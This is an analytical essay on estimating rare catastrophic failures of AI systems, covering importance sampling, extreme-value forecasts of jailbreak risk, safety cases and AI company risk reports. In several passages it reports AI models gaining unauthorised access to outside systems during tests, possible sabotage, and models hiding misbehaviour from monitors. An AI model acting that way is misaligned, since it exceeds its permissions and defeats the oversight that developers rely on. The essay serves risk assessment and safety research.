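|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99% |

A clean record is most useful for forecasting a period of about the same length. Rushby and colleagues use this to explain how regulators can reasonably approve an aircraft type after perhaps 1,000 test flights, even though it may go on to make hundreds of millions. At first they need confidence only in the next six months of a small fleet. If nothing goes wrong, that record supports confidence in the next six months of a larger fleet. This "bootstrapping" limits how many aircraft are flying while the record is still short, but it does not remove the risk. With an initial belief of 90%, the chance of a failure at some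 point in the type's life could still be as high as 10%.

The initial belief needs evidence of its own. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using the record of an organisation's earlier products, or the share of faults that a checking method is known to catch. But nobody can be certain that the earlier products were free of faults, even after years without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property of software turns out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to justify an initial belief of 99% rather than 90%, although 99% allows only a tenth as much risk.

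This reasoning doesn't suit a language model directly, because ordinary sampling gives every forbidden text some chance of appearing. It better suits a small program around the model, such as one that blocks payments above a limit.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analyse this kind of pairing, with one complex, presumably faulty component and another simple enough to be "possibly perfect". Zhao and colleagues explain in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the chance of both failing is at most the probability that the complex one fails multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. If an AI agent attempts a forbidden payment once in 10,000 runs, and there is a 1% chance that the blocking program has a fault, the chance that a forbidden payment goes through on a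 given run is at most 1 in a million.

Two ordinary failure rates can't be multiplied like this, because both components may fail on the same difficult inputs. Here, though, the second number is the chance that the blocking program has any fault at all. The result is still an average over two possibilities. A perfect program lets no forbidden payment through, but with a faulty one, as many as 1 run in 10,000 could end in a forbidden payment.

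### What a fleet record supports

Self-driving cars crash, so a method that relies on a record without failures does not fit them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the approach to records that include failures and calculates the probability that the failure rate per mile is below a required limit.

*Fortune* (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the robotaxi company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough that this distance provides good evidence about their average rate on the roads where the cars drove.

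A failure-free record is much weaker evidence about rare events than about common ones. If a certain kind of crash has never happened in 270 million miles, the rule of three limits its rate to about one per 90 million miles. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet that was no safer would still have a 7% chance of driving 270 million miles without a fatal crash.

The average also covers many different situations. Suppose an unusual road layout comes up once in 10 million miles. The fleet would have met it about 27 times, and even if the cars handled it correctly every time, their true failure rate on that layout could still be about 10%. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing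 was hit, so these incidents would not appear in a count of injury crashes. They are consistent with the 82% figure, but show that a fleet can have a very good average and still handle a rare situation badly.

Software updates complicate the record further, because miles driven before an update tested the earlier version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that use those miles as evidence about the new version, assuming the update was an improvement. It also describes a formal version of bootstrapping for self-driving cars, which ties each stage of deployment to a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a set period.

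### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Developers can use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a failure that is too rare to wait for. They sample outputs from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each failure by the original model's probability of producing that output, divided by the copy's probability of producing it.

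Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the altered copy gives it with probability 0.5. About 250 of 500 answers from the copy will be harmful. Each counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true probability. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

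The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the original model fails in ways that the copy rarely does. Suppose the original also gives a second harmful answer with probability 0.0009, but the copy gives it with probability 0.00001. If the developer samples 500 answers from the copy, there is a 99.5% chance that this one will not appear, and the estimate will be about 0.0001, a tenth of the true rate. If it does appear, the estimate jumps to about 0.18, which is 180 times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get an estimate that is far too low.

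Angell and colleagues create the copy by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They look for settings that keep the copy reasonably close to the original. They estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to measure anything much rarer. The method needs access to the model's weights and relies on a judge model that can make mistakes.

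In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the copy instead. Training rewards the copy for moving towards the rare event and penalises it for moving too far from the original model. They tested events as rare as one in a billion, which ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion outputs to estimate with a typical error of 10%. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in their most easily checked tests, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used in training.

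These estimates are useful mainly for their order of magnitude. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion might therefore be estimated at anywhere from 1 in 16 billion to 1 in 63 million. Most of the test events were artificial, such as a chosen token appearing in the output, because the researchers could calculate their true probabilities separately. Harmful behaviour is harder to define and to steer towards. Yang and colleagues warn that their check on sample quality can give a good result even when the copy has missed an entire way for the event to happen.

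### Extrapolating to more queries

These methods estimate the risk for one prompt at a time, and small changes in wording can change that risk greatly. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A developer therefore also needs to know how high the risk will be for the worst of the many prompts that users will send.

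Jones and colleagues forecast this from a small test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and look at how the highest value grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that if p is the highest elicitation probability, −log(−log p) often rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

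Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 9 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 3,000 chance. The natural logarithm of the chance has halved from about −16 to −8. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 55, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 7. The developer would expect a serious problem after release even though the behaviour probably never appeared in the test.

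Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their combinations of test and deployment size. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A low forecast is the more dangerous error because it could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

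Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In 75% of cases in a smaller test with sampled answers, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of success. Importance sampling could reduce the computation such tests need. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates on 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests and closely predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. This extrapolation is much shorter than the hundredfold one from 900 to 90,000.

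Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations only up to a factor of about 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment is a factor of a million. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which fails when attackers adapt. The method also cannot predict a separate kind of failure that has no effect on the test results. If a model misbehaves only on queries containing a phrase that occurs in one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of not including that phrase, and the ten highest values may not reflect the risk.

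### Looking inside the model

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate such risks without finding an input that causes the failure. Its proposed methods examine how the network calculates its output. In the simplest one, the researchers treat the activations in each layer as following a bell curve, described by their averages and how they vary together. They work out how each layer changes this description, and use the description of the final layer to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

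Suppose the final layer produces a single number, and a catastrophe occurs when it exceeds 6. If the number follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, we can calculate that the probability of catastrophe is about one in a billion without running the model a billion times. But suppose a rare trigger sets the number to 10 on one input in a million. This hardly changes the average or the standard deviation, so a bell curve fitted to them would still give a probability of about one in a billion, which is a thousand times too low.

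The group considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, partly because it loses information about how different layers computed related values. When the group described the programme, its methods had not beaten importance sampling in its experiments. In a 2024 study of rare outputs, Gabe Wu and Jacob Hilton, who both worked on the programme, estimated how often random inputs would make one chosen token the model's most likely next token. According to Yang and colleagues, Wu and Hilton's importance sampling searched for inputs that made this happen more often. The task is well defined and easy to check, but a single token is far simpler than a harmful plan.

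Precise estimates may be infeasible in general, because the problem includes calculations that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do. The Alignment Research Center hopes that rough estimates will be enough for its main concern, which is a model that deliberately causes harm when it gets the chance. Such a model should have a much higher probability of catastrophe than a well-meaning one, so even an estimate that is wrong by a large factor could distinguish them. The comparison also needs a program that recognises catastrophic actions, and the group says it doesn't yet know how to build one that is reliable enough. A model able to identify a harmful action that the program could never recognise could take it without raising its estimated risk.

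## What do safety cases claim?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A measured failure rate isn't enough to decide whether to release a system, so a safety case also sets out what rate is low enough and why the tests are a good guide to real use. Developers usually write one before a major decision, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator then decides.

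Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts.

- The objective is what has to be true for the system to be safe enough, such as a limit on the probability of a disaster.
- The argument explains why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective.
- The evidence includes test results, red-team reports and the judgements of experts.
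- The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are on.

The objective, or top claim, determines what kind of guarantee the case offers. "This agent never pays an unapproved account" is a worst-case claim, and a single such payment would refute it. "This agent pays an unapproved account less than once in a million payments" is a claim about an average. The evidence must also use the same units as the claim. A failure rate per conversation can't support a limit on risk per year until someone estimates how many conversations there will be in a year.

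Buhl and colleagues say the top claim of a safety case must be about an outcome. "We tested the system with the latest methods" describes a process, so it can serve only as evidence. Reviewers should also assume the system is unsafe until they have a convincing argument that it is safe.

A safety case's scope can expire. In Buhl and colleagues' sample case, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompts and supporting software, and has to write a new case once improvements exceed that allowance. Use of a model can also fall outside the scope without anyone noticing. A case that assumed Anthropic's bioweapon filters were always on would not have covered the contractor chats that Constantin described.

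### Top claims proposed for AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers argue that the probability of their AI systems causing a catastrophe during a "deployment window" is below some limit, such as 0.1%. The window is the period for which the developer has approval to run the systems. A catastrophe is large-scale devastation of a stated severity, such as thousands of deaths. The claim covers misuse by people as well as harm that AI systems cause on their own. It applies to the whole collection of models, software and human overseers, which could include millions of copies of one model.

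Buhl and colleagues give a much stricter objective as an illustration. Under this objective, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. They don't claim that anyone could show that a current system meets it.

Both claims are chance constraints, so an event that kills 1,000 people counts the same as one that kills a billion. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend lower probability limits for more severe outcomes, as in aviation.

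If the deployment window is one year, the limit of 0.1% is 10,000 times as high as the limit of 1 in 10 million. Suppose ten developers each run their systems at the limit for 50 years, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39% under the 0.1% limit and about 1 in 20,000 under the limit of 1 in 10 million. The length of the window also matters, because a developer who gets a new allowance of 0.1% every month could run a risk of about 1.2% a year.

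To support the top claim, Clymer and colleagues first break it into specific outcomes that must not happen, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers. They then describe four kinds of argument.

- Inability: the systems could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- Control: they could not cause one with the existing restrictions in place.
- Trustworthiness: they could cause one, but they reliably behave as intended.
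- Deference: AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the systems to be safe.

Inability and control arguments resemble worst-case guarantees. A developer making one assumes that a user or model will look for the best available way to cause harm, then tries to show that it would fail. These arguments are only as good as the red team's list of strategies. Trustworthiness arguments depend more on averages, because they start from how a model behaved in tests. Clymer and colleagues warn that rare inputs may be missing from those tests but appear in deployment, and that users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did.

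In 2025, Anthropic tried to write a safety case for a real model, Claude Opus 4. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes it as the first safety case from a leading AI company about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine pathways to catastrophe. Bowman found that current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, which weakens any argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm. Anthropic therefore combined partial evidence about the model's abilities, its aims and the company's chances of catching misaligned behavior.

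### Targets in older industries

Aviation, nuclear power and industrial engineering have used numerical targets for decades. The table gives figures from the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular AC 25.1309-1, the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety document INSAG-12, and the industrial standard IEC 61508.

| Field | Event | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft | One type of catastrophic system failure | Below about 1 in a billion per flight hour |
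| Existing nuclear plants | Severe damage to the reactor core | Below about 1 in 10,000 per year of operation |
| New nuclear plants | Severe damage to the reactor core | Below about 1 in 100,000 per year of operation |
| Industrial safety function in continuous use, strictest level | Dangerous failure | Between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Industrial safety function needed only occasionally, strictest level | Failure when needed | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per use |

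An industrial safety function is a task such as cutting off the fuel when a boiler overheats. The standard has four levels, and each allows ten times as many failures as the level above it.

These targets are all limits on probabilities. A country with 100 reactors that only just met the target for existing plants would average one case of severe core damage per century. The aviation target is explicitly an average. Engineers predict how many times a failure will occur over the lives of all aircraft of a type, then divide by their total flight hours, so some flights can carry a much higher risk than others.

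Regulators derived the aviation figure by dividing an overall target. Historical records suggested that serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft might have 100 types of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 1 in a billion per flight hour. This is the same union-bound reasoning used to divide a robot's allowed collision risk among its steps.

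Aviation regulators also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Suppose an engineer calculates that a bolt will break once in a trillion flight hours. The bolt easily meets the numerical target, but if its breaking alone would bring down the aircraft, the design still violates the rule. In effect, the rule is a worst-case guarantee over all single failures, and it protects passengers if the engineer's calculation is wrong.

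Other industries have similar rules. US reactor regulations require key safety systems to keep working after any single component failure. IEC 61508 limits the safety integrity level that developers can claim for a design according to how many hardware faults it can tolerate, whatever its calculated failure rate.

The numbers mostly concern hardware that wears out or breaks at random. Aviation and industrial standards for software rely mainly on strict development and checking, because engineers can't measure such low failure rates by testing. So an AI developer who applied the one-in-a-billion target to a neural network would be holding it to a measured failure rate, which aviation regulators don't require for ordinary flight software.

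### What "very low" leaves out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rates four threats in words.

| Threat | Rating | Event | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | "Very low but not negligible" | A model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and so raises the risk of a later catastrophe | The model itself |
| Automated research | "Very low" | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or helps AI systems cause catastrophic harm | People who control the AI, or the AI itself |
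| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Someone obtains such a weapon with AI help, which could lead to catastrophic harm | Individuals or small groups with limited resources |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | An attack causes damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Better-resourced groups, such as teams with expert help |

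The events and adversaries are fairly clear. The summary covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally, but gives no unit of exposure, such as a year or a million conversations. It also gives no time span. Anthropic plans a new report every three to six months, but sabotage of safety research could lead to a catastrophe years later. Only the last rating mentions confidence, and it has no number. A reader can't tell whether "very low" means 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in 10 million.

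The sabotage threat is even harder to interpret because the event is a change in a probability. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a large proportion, such as 50%. Suppose successful sabotage would raise that likelihood from 2% to 3%. If the chance of such sabotage is 1 in 1,000, the threat adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability of catastrophe, and "very low" could refer to either the chance of sabotage or the amount it adds.

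In its footnote on this threat, Anthropic reasons in terms of expected harm, noting that a 50% rise in the likelihood of a catastrophe has about half the expected harm of the catastrophe itself. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the same approach. One of its main claims is "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", which can be true even if there is a very small chance of catastrophe.

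Expected harm can rise even as a model's behaviour improves. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, as its best-aligned release so far but also probably its riskiest in terms of misalignment. The model's *System Card* (2026) compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger by leading them on harder climbs. For example, a model that causes a serious incident in 1 task per million would cause 10 in 10 million tasks. A model that is five times as careful but does 500 million tasks would cause 100.

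A risk rating can be hard to check when it is given without numbers. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. People who read only the summary had no figure that would have revealed the mistake.

Ratings can also depend on one another, and an argument by comparison is only as reliable as the rating it starts from. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, Anthropic argues partly by comparison with Fable 5. It had rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and it found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw no new concerning tendencies. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in a report that covered Mythos 5, another configuration of the same model as Fable 5.

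SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. In a later system card, Anthropic said its assessment reflected "increased uncertainty" after those incidents. Uncertainty alone can raise an estimate that is close to zero, so readers can't tell from a single word whether the rating rose because of a change in the most likely value or in the worst plausible one.

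### What outside reviewers can check

METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it found several supporting claims weak, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about frequent problems, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

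METR was more critical of the February rating for automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the words "very low". The rating may still be correct, but a safety case is supposed to justify the claims it makes.

Later in the year, METR reviewed the August section on the same threat with much more access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic expects automated research to become a possible concern when AI doubles the pace of progress. A model can cross such a threshold and still pose a low risk. Similarly, Buhl and colleagues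 say that a developer who shows that a model is below a threshold must also explain why models below it are safe enough.

Reviewers who see only a developer's own report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't independently confirm the test results behind it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

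Even a reviewer with full access may overlook a threat that the developer left out. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. They note that an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, recommended a similar change. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who say safety cases give false assurance. They report little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

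### Claims from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI acknowledges that its own practice is far from a full safety case. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The company wants structured safety documents before any leading-edge reinforcement learning run continues, which is earlier than the usual point of deciding whether to release a model. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. In Buhl and colleagues' terms, these can be evidence for a claim about an outcome, but they can't replace the claim.

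Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layers of protection: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further safeguards after release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that training takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

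The 35-second figure is more precise than "very low", but it limits only the delay between an instruction to stop and the stop itself. It doesn't include the time someone takes to notice a problem, or give the probability that a catastrophe will happen first. An agent that issues one command per second could issue 35 more after the instruction. If the limit always holds, it is a worst-case guarantee about one safeguard and could be useful evidence in a safety case about slow-moving harm.

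The layers serve the same purpose as aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, since a harmful action would have to get past more than one of them. The comparison holds only if the layers fail separately. If a company uses copies of one model to do the work and to monitor it, a single flaw in that model could defeat both layers.

OpenAI's definitions of a catastrophic event also vary. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework covers scenarios in which a model could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that the two documents may define catastrophic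 risk differently. An accident that killed 200 people would count under the first definition but not the second, and neither definition sets a maximum probability for such an event.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case and can release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The framework names types of adversary and harm, but it doesn't define "acceptable" with a probability.

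An assessment can at least state clearly what period it covers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of AI agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, so its findings do not cover models the companies started using later.

### From four incidents to "low" risk

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a count from which readers can calculate an average failure rate. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. The company reports searching about 481 million transcripts for more cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs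 of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. But most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so an incident was probably impossible in them. Among the 9.2 million that did show signs, the rate is 1 in 2.3 million. An earlier search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have been online, or about 1 in 47,000. The highest of these rates is more than 2,500 times the lowest.

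Anthropic did not calculate its August rating from such a rate, and the wider search came later. But we can put the rate into an argument like the August report's to see how far an average can support that argument.

1. In the transcripts searched, models broke into real systems about once in 120 million.
2. Future use will resemble those transcripts, so such incidents will stay rare.
3. The known incidents were narrow in scope, so the expected harm from known misalignment is low.
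4. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic would probably detect and stop it.
5. The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is therefore low.

The first step is sound if the search missed few incidents. Finding all four known cases is a weak check, because a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The second step needs more support, because all four incidents occurred in tests that one outside partner had built, and a similar error elsewhere could cause another cluster.

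The average stops supporting the argument at the third step because it measures only how often models broke into systems, while expected harm also depends on how bad the worst cases could be. Anthropic says that the models in these four incidents never strayed from trying to solve their exercises. That is reassuring about those incidents, but models could behave differently in the next one.

The search found no catastrophes, so by the rule of three, the rate of catastrophes in similar transcripts is below about 1 in 160 million with 95% confidence, provided the transcripts are independent and the search would have caught one. If the models produced a billion transcripts a year, that limit would still allow about six catastrophes a year. To meet the sample objective of Buhl and colleagues, the limit would have to be about 60 million times lower. The real risk may well be that low, but showing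 this would take other evidence, such as evidence about what the models can do and how closely people watch them.

The fourth step uses a different average, the share of harmful actions that Anthropic detects. For reversible harm, the August argument is that a misaligned model would probably try many times, that monitors would cover many attempts, and that Anthropic would catch at least one and fix the problem. Suppose monitors cover 80% of attempts and catch 5% of those, or 4% of all attempts. If the attempts are independent, the monitors have a 98% chance of catching at least one in 100. If a single attempt is enough to cause a catastrophe, they have a 4% chance of catching it.

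Anthropic had noted this weakness in its report on Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), which found strong reassurance about harm that would require a model to act reliably over a long period without being caught, but less about harm from one-off actions. The August report separately claims that irreversible threats inside the company are also likely to be mitigated, but that claim can't rely on catching a later attempt.

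Several steps also depend on the August report's first claim, "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". If a model could hide its misbehaviour, the search might miss incidents, the known cases might not be typical and the monitors might fail, all for the same reason. Multiplying the chances that each claim is wrong, as if the errors were independent, would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that the claims are all wrong together.

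### Are uncertain numbers worth having?

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that AI developers should estimate risks in numbers. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for spacecraft and nuclear plants. They list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. For example, if a certain pipe at a nuclear plant breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100 when needed, that sequence damages the core about once in 100,000 years. Adding up the rates for all the sequences gives an estimate of how often the plant's core will be damaged.

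Neural networks don't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and they can fail in ways that no engineer listed. A company may also retrain a model after the assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore replace exact probabilities with broad bands, each typically covering a factor of ten. Assessors work through a system's abilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

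People can see more easily when they disagree about a risk if they state it as a number. Two board members might both accept "very low" when one means 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 10 million. Numerical estimates can also be combined. The August report considers eight pathways to catastrophe from misalignment, and eight risks of 1 in 1,000 could total nearly 1%, which few people would call very low. Clymer and colleagues give developers the option of assigning a probability to each claim in a safety case and combining these into an overall estimate.

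The main objection is that the numbers are too uncertain to mean much. If a path to catastrophe has five steps, the estimate for each could be ten times too high or too low. If all five are off by that much in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 100,000. The true risk could then be 1 in 100 when the reported figure is 1 in 10 million, but a busy reader will probably remember only the reported figure. The chance that the argument itself is flawed, which Ord and colleagues emphasised, adds to the uncertainty and is even harder to estimate.

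The objection about false precision is strongest when a developer uses a number to show that a system is safe enough. If the limit is 1 in 10 million and the plausible range runs from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000, the estimate can't show that the system meets the limit. But if the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the system fails even on the most favourable estimate. Rough numbers can therefore justify stopping a project more easily than continuing it. A developer who describes the risk only in words avoids the objection, but the uncertainty remains and is harder for others to see.

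The nuclear industry had this argument in the 1970s. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probabilities of serious accidents, and in 1978 a review committee concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The study had also identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as major sources of risk, when regulators were paying more attention to large pipe breaks. In 1979, a stuck valve at Three Mile Island let coolant escape, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

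## Which guarantee suits catastrophic and irreversible harm?

Industrial safety targets, such as aviation's one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour, aim to make disasters rare. After a crash, investigators look for the cause and other aircraft keep flying. No such recovery would be possible if an event killed everyone or left AI systems in control of resources people could not take back. Some writers think an average still covers such events if the harm is assigned a large enough value. Others think averages mislead when a single loss is final, and some want certain acts ruled out whatever the benefits.

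### Giving catastrophe its true weight

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. It gives each outcome a number, its utility, and recommends the option with the highest average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with a doctor who has three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A relieves the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C cures the patient and the other kills him, but the doctor can't tell which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, drug A averages 90 and the other two each average 0. The calculation already includes the risk of death, so the doctor needs no separate rule against taking it.

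In the same way, a 1 in a million chance of killing 8 billion people counts as much as 8,000 certain deaths, or more if the loss of future generations also counts.

One argument for this view compares a policy that kills one person, picked at random from a million, with a policy that has slightly less than a 1 in a million chance of killing them all. Each person is slightly safer under the second policy. If a policy that improves everyone's prospects is better overall, the second is better, and a catastrophe deserves no weight beyond its expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of this argument that concerns benefits rather than deaths. The argument is less convincing if the million are everyone alive, because their deaths would also prevent all future lives.

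The costs used in training rarely reflect the full harm of a catastrophe. Many proofs assume costs between 0 and 1, and some cost models score answers on that scale. Suppose one chatbot gives a rude answer in 1 conversation in 100, scored 0.5, and another gives working instructions for starting a plague in 1 in 1,000, scored 1. Their average costs are 0.005 and 0.001, so the second looks five times as safe. If a rude answer actually causes 1 unit of harm and the instructions cause a million, the average harm per conversation is 0.01 for the first chatbot and 1,000 for the second.

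A developer could rescale the harm scores so that the plague instructions score 1 and a rude answer scores a millionth. But a useful limit on the average score would then also be about a millionth, and by the rule of three, supporting that limit with 95% confidence would take 3 million conversations without plague instructions. When the scores reflect how severe each harm is, a limit on the average is about as hard to establish as a direct limit on the probability of the worst event.

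### When one loss ends everything

If 1,000 companies each grow by 5% a year but have a 1% chance each year of going bankrupt, their combined wealth grows by about 4% a year on average. After a century, the average company is worth about 48 times its starting value, but about 63% of the companies are worth nothing and the survivors are worth about 130 times their starting value. The average is a good guide for an investor who owns a share of all the companies, but a poor one for somebody whose livelihood depends on a single company. Humanity is in the second position because there are no other copies of it to average over.

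Nassim Taleb and colleagues built a version of the precautionary principle on this idea in 2014. They apply it only to ruin, meaning harm that is widespread and irreversible. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails here because even a small risk of ruin becomes a certainty if people keep taking it.

For a constant risk, that is correct. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. But the risk may change over time. If pₜ is the risk in year t for a civilisation that has survived until then, its chance of surviving T years is

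(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

Because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), this product is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the yearly risks. If the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero. If the sum is finite, the risks after some year add up to less than 1, so by the union bound the civilisation has some chance of avoiding all of them. Long-run survival is therefore possible only if no year brings certain disaster and the yearly risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

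| Yearly risk | Survives 100 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 91% | 0 |
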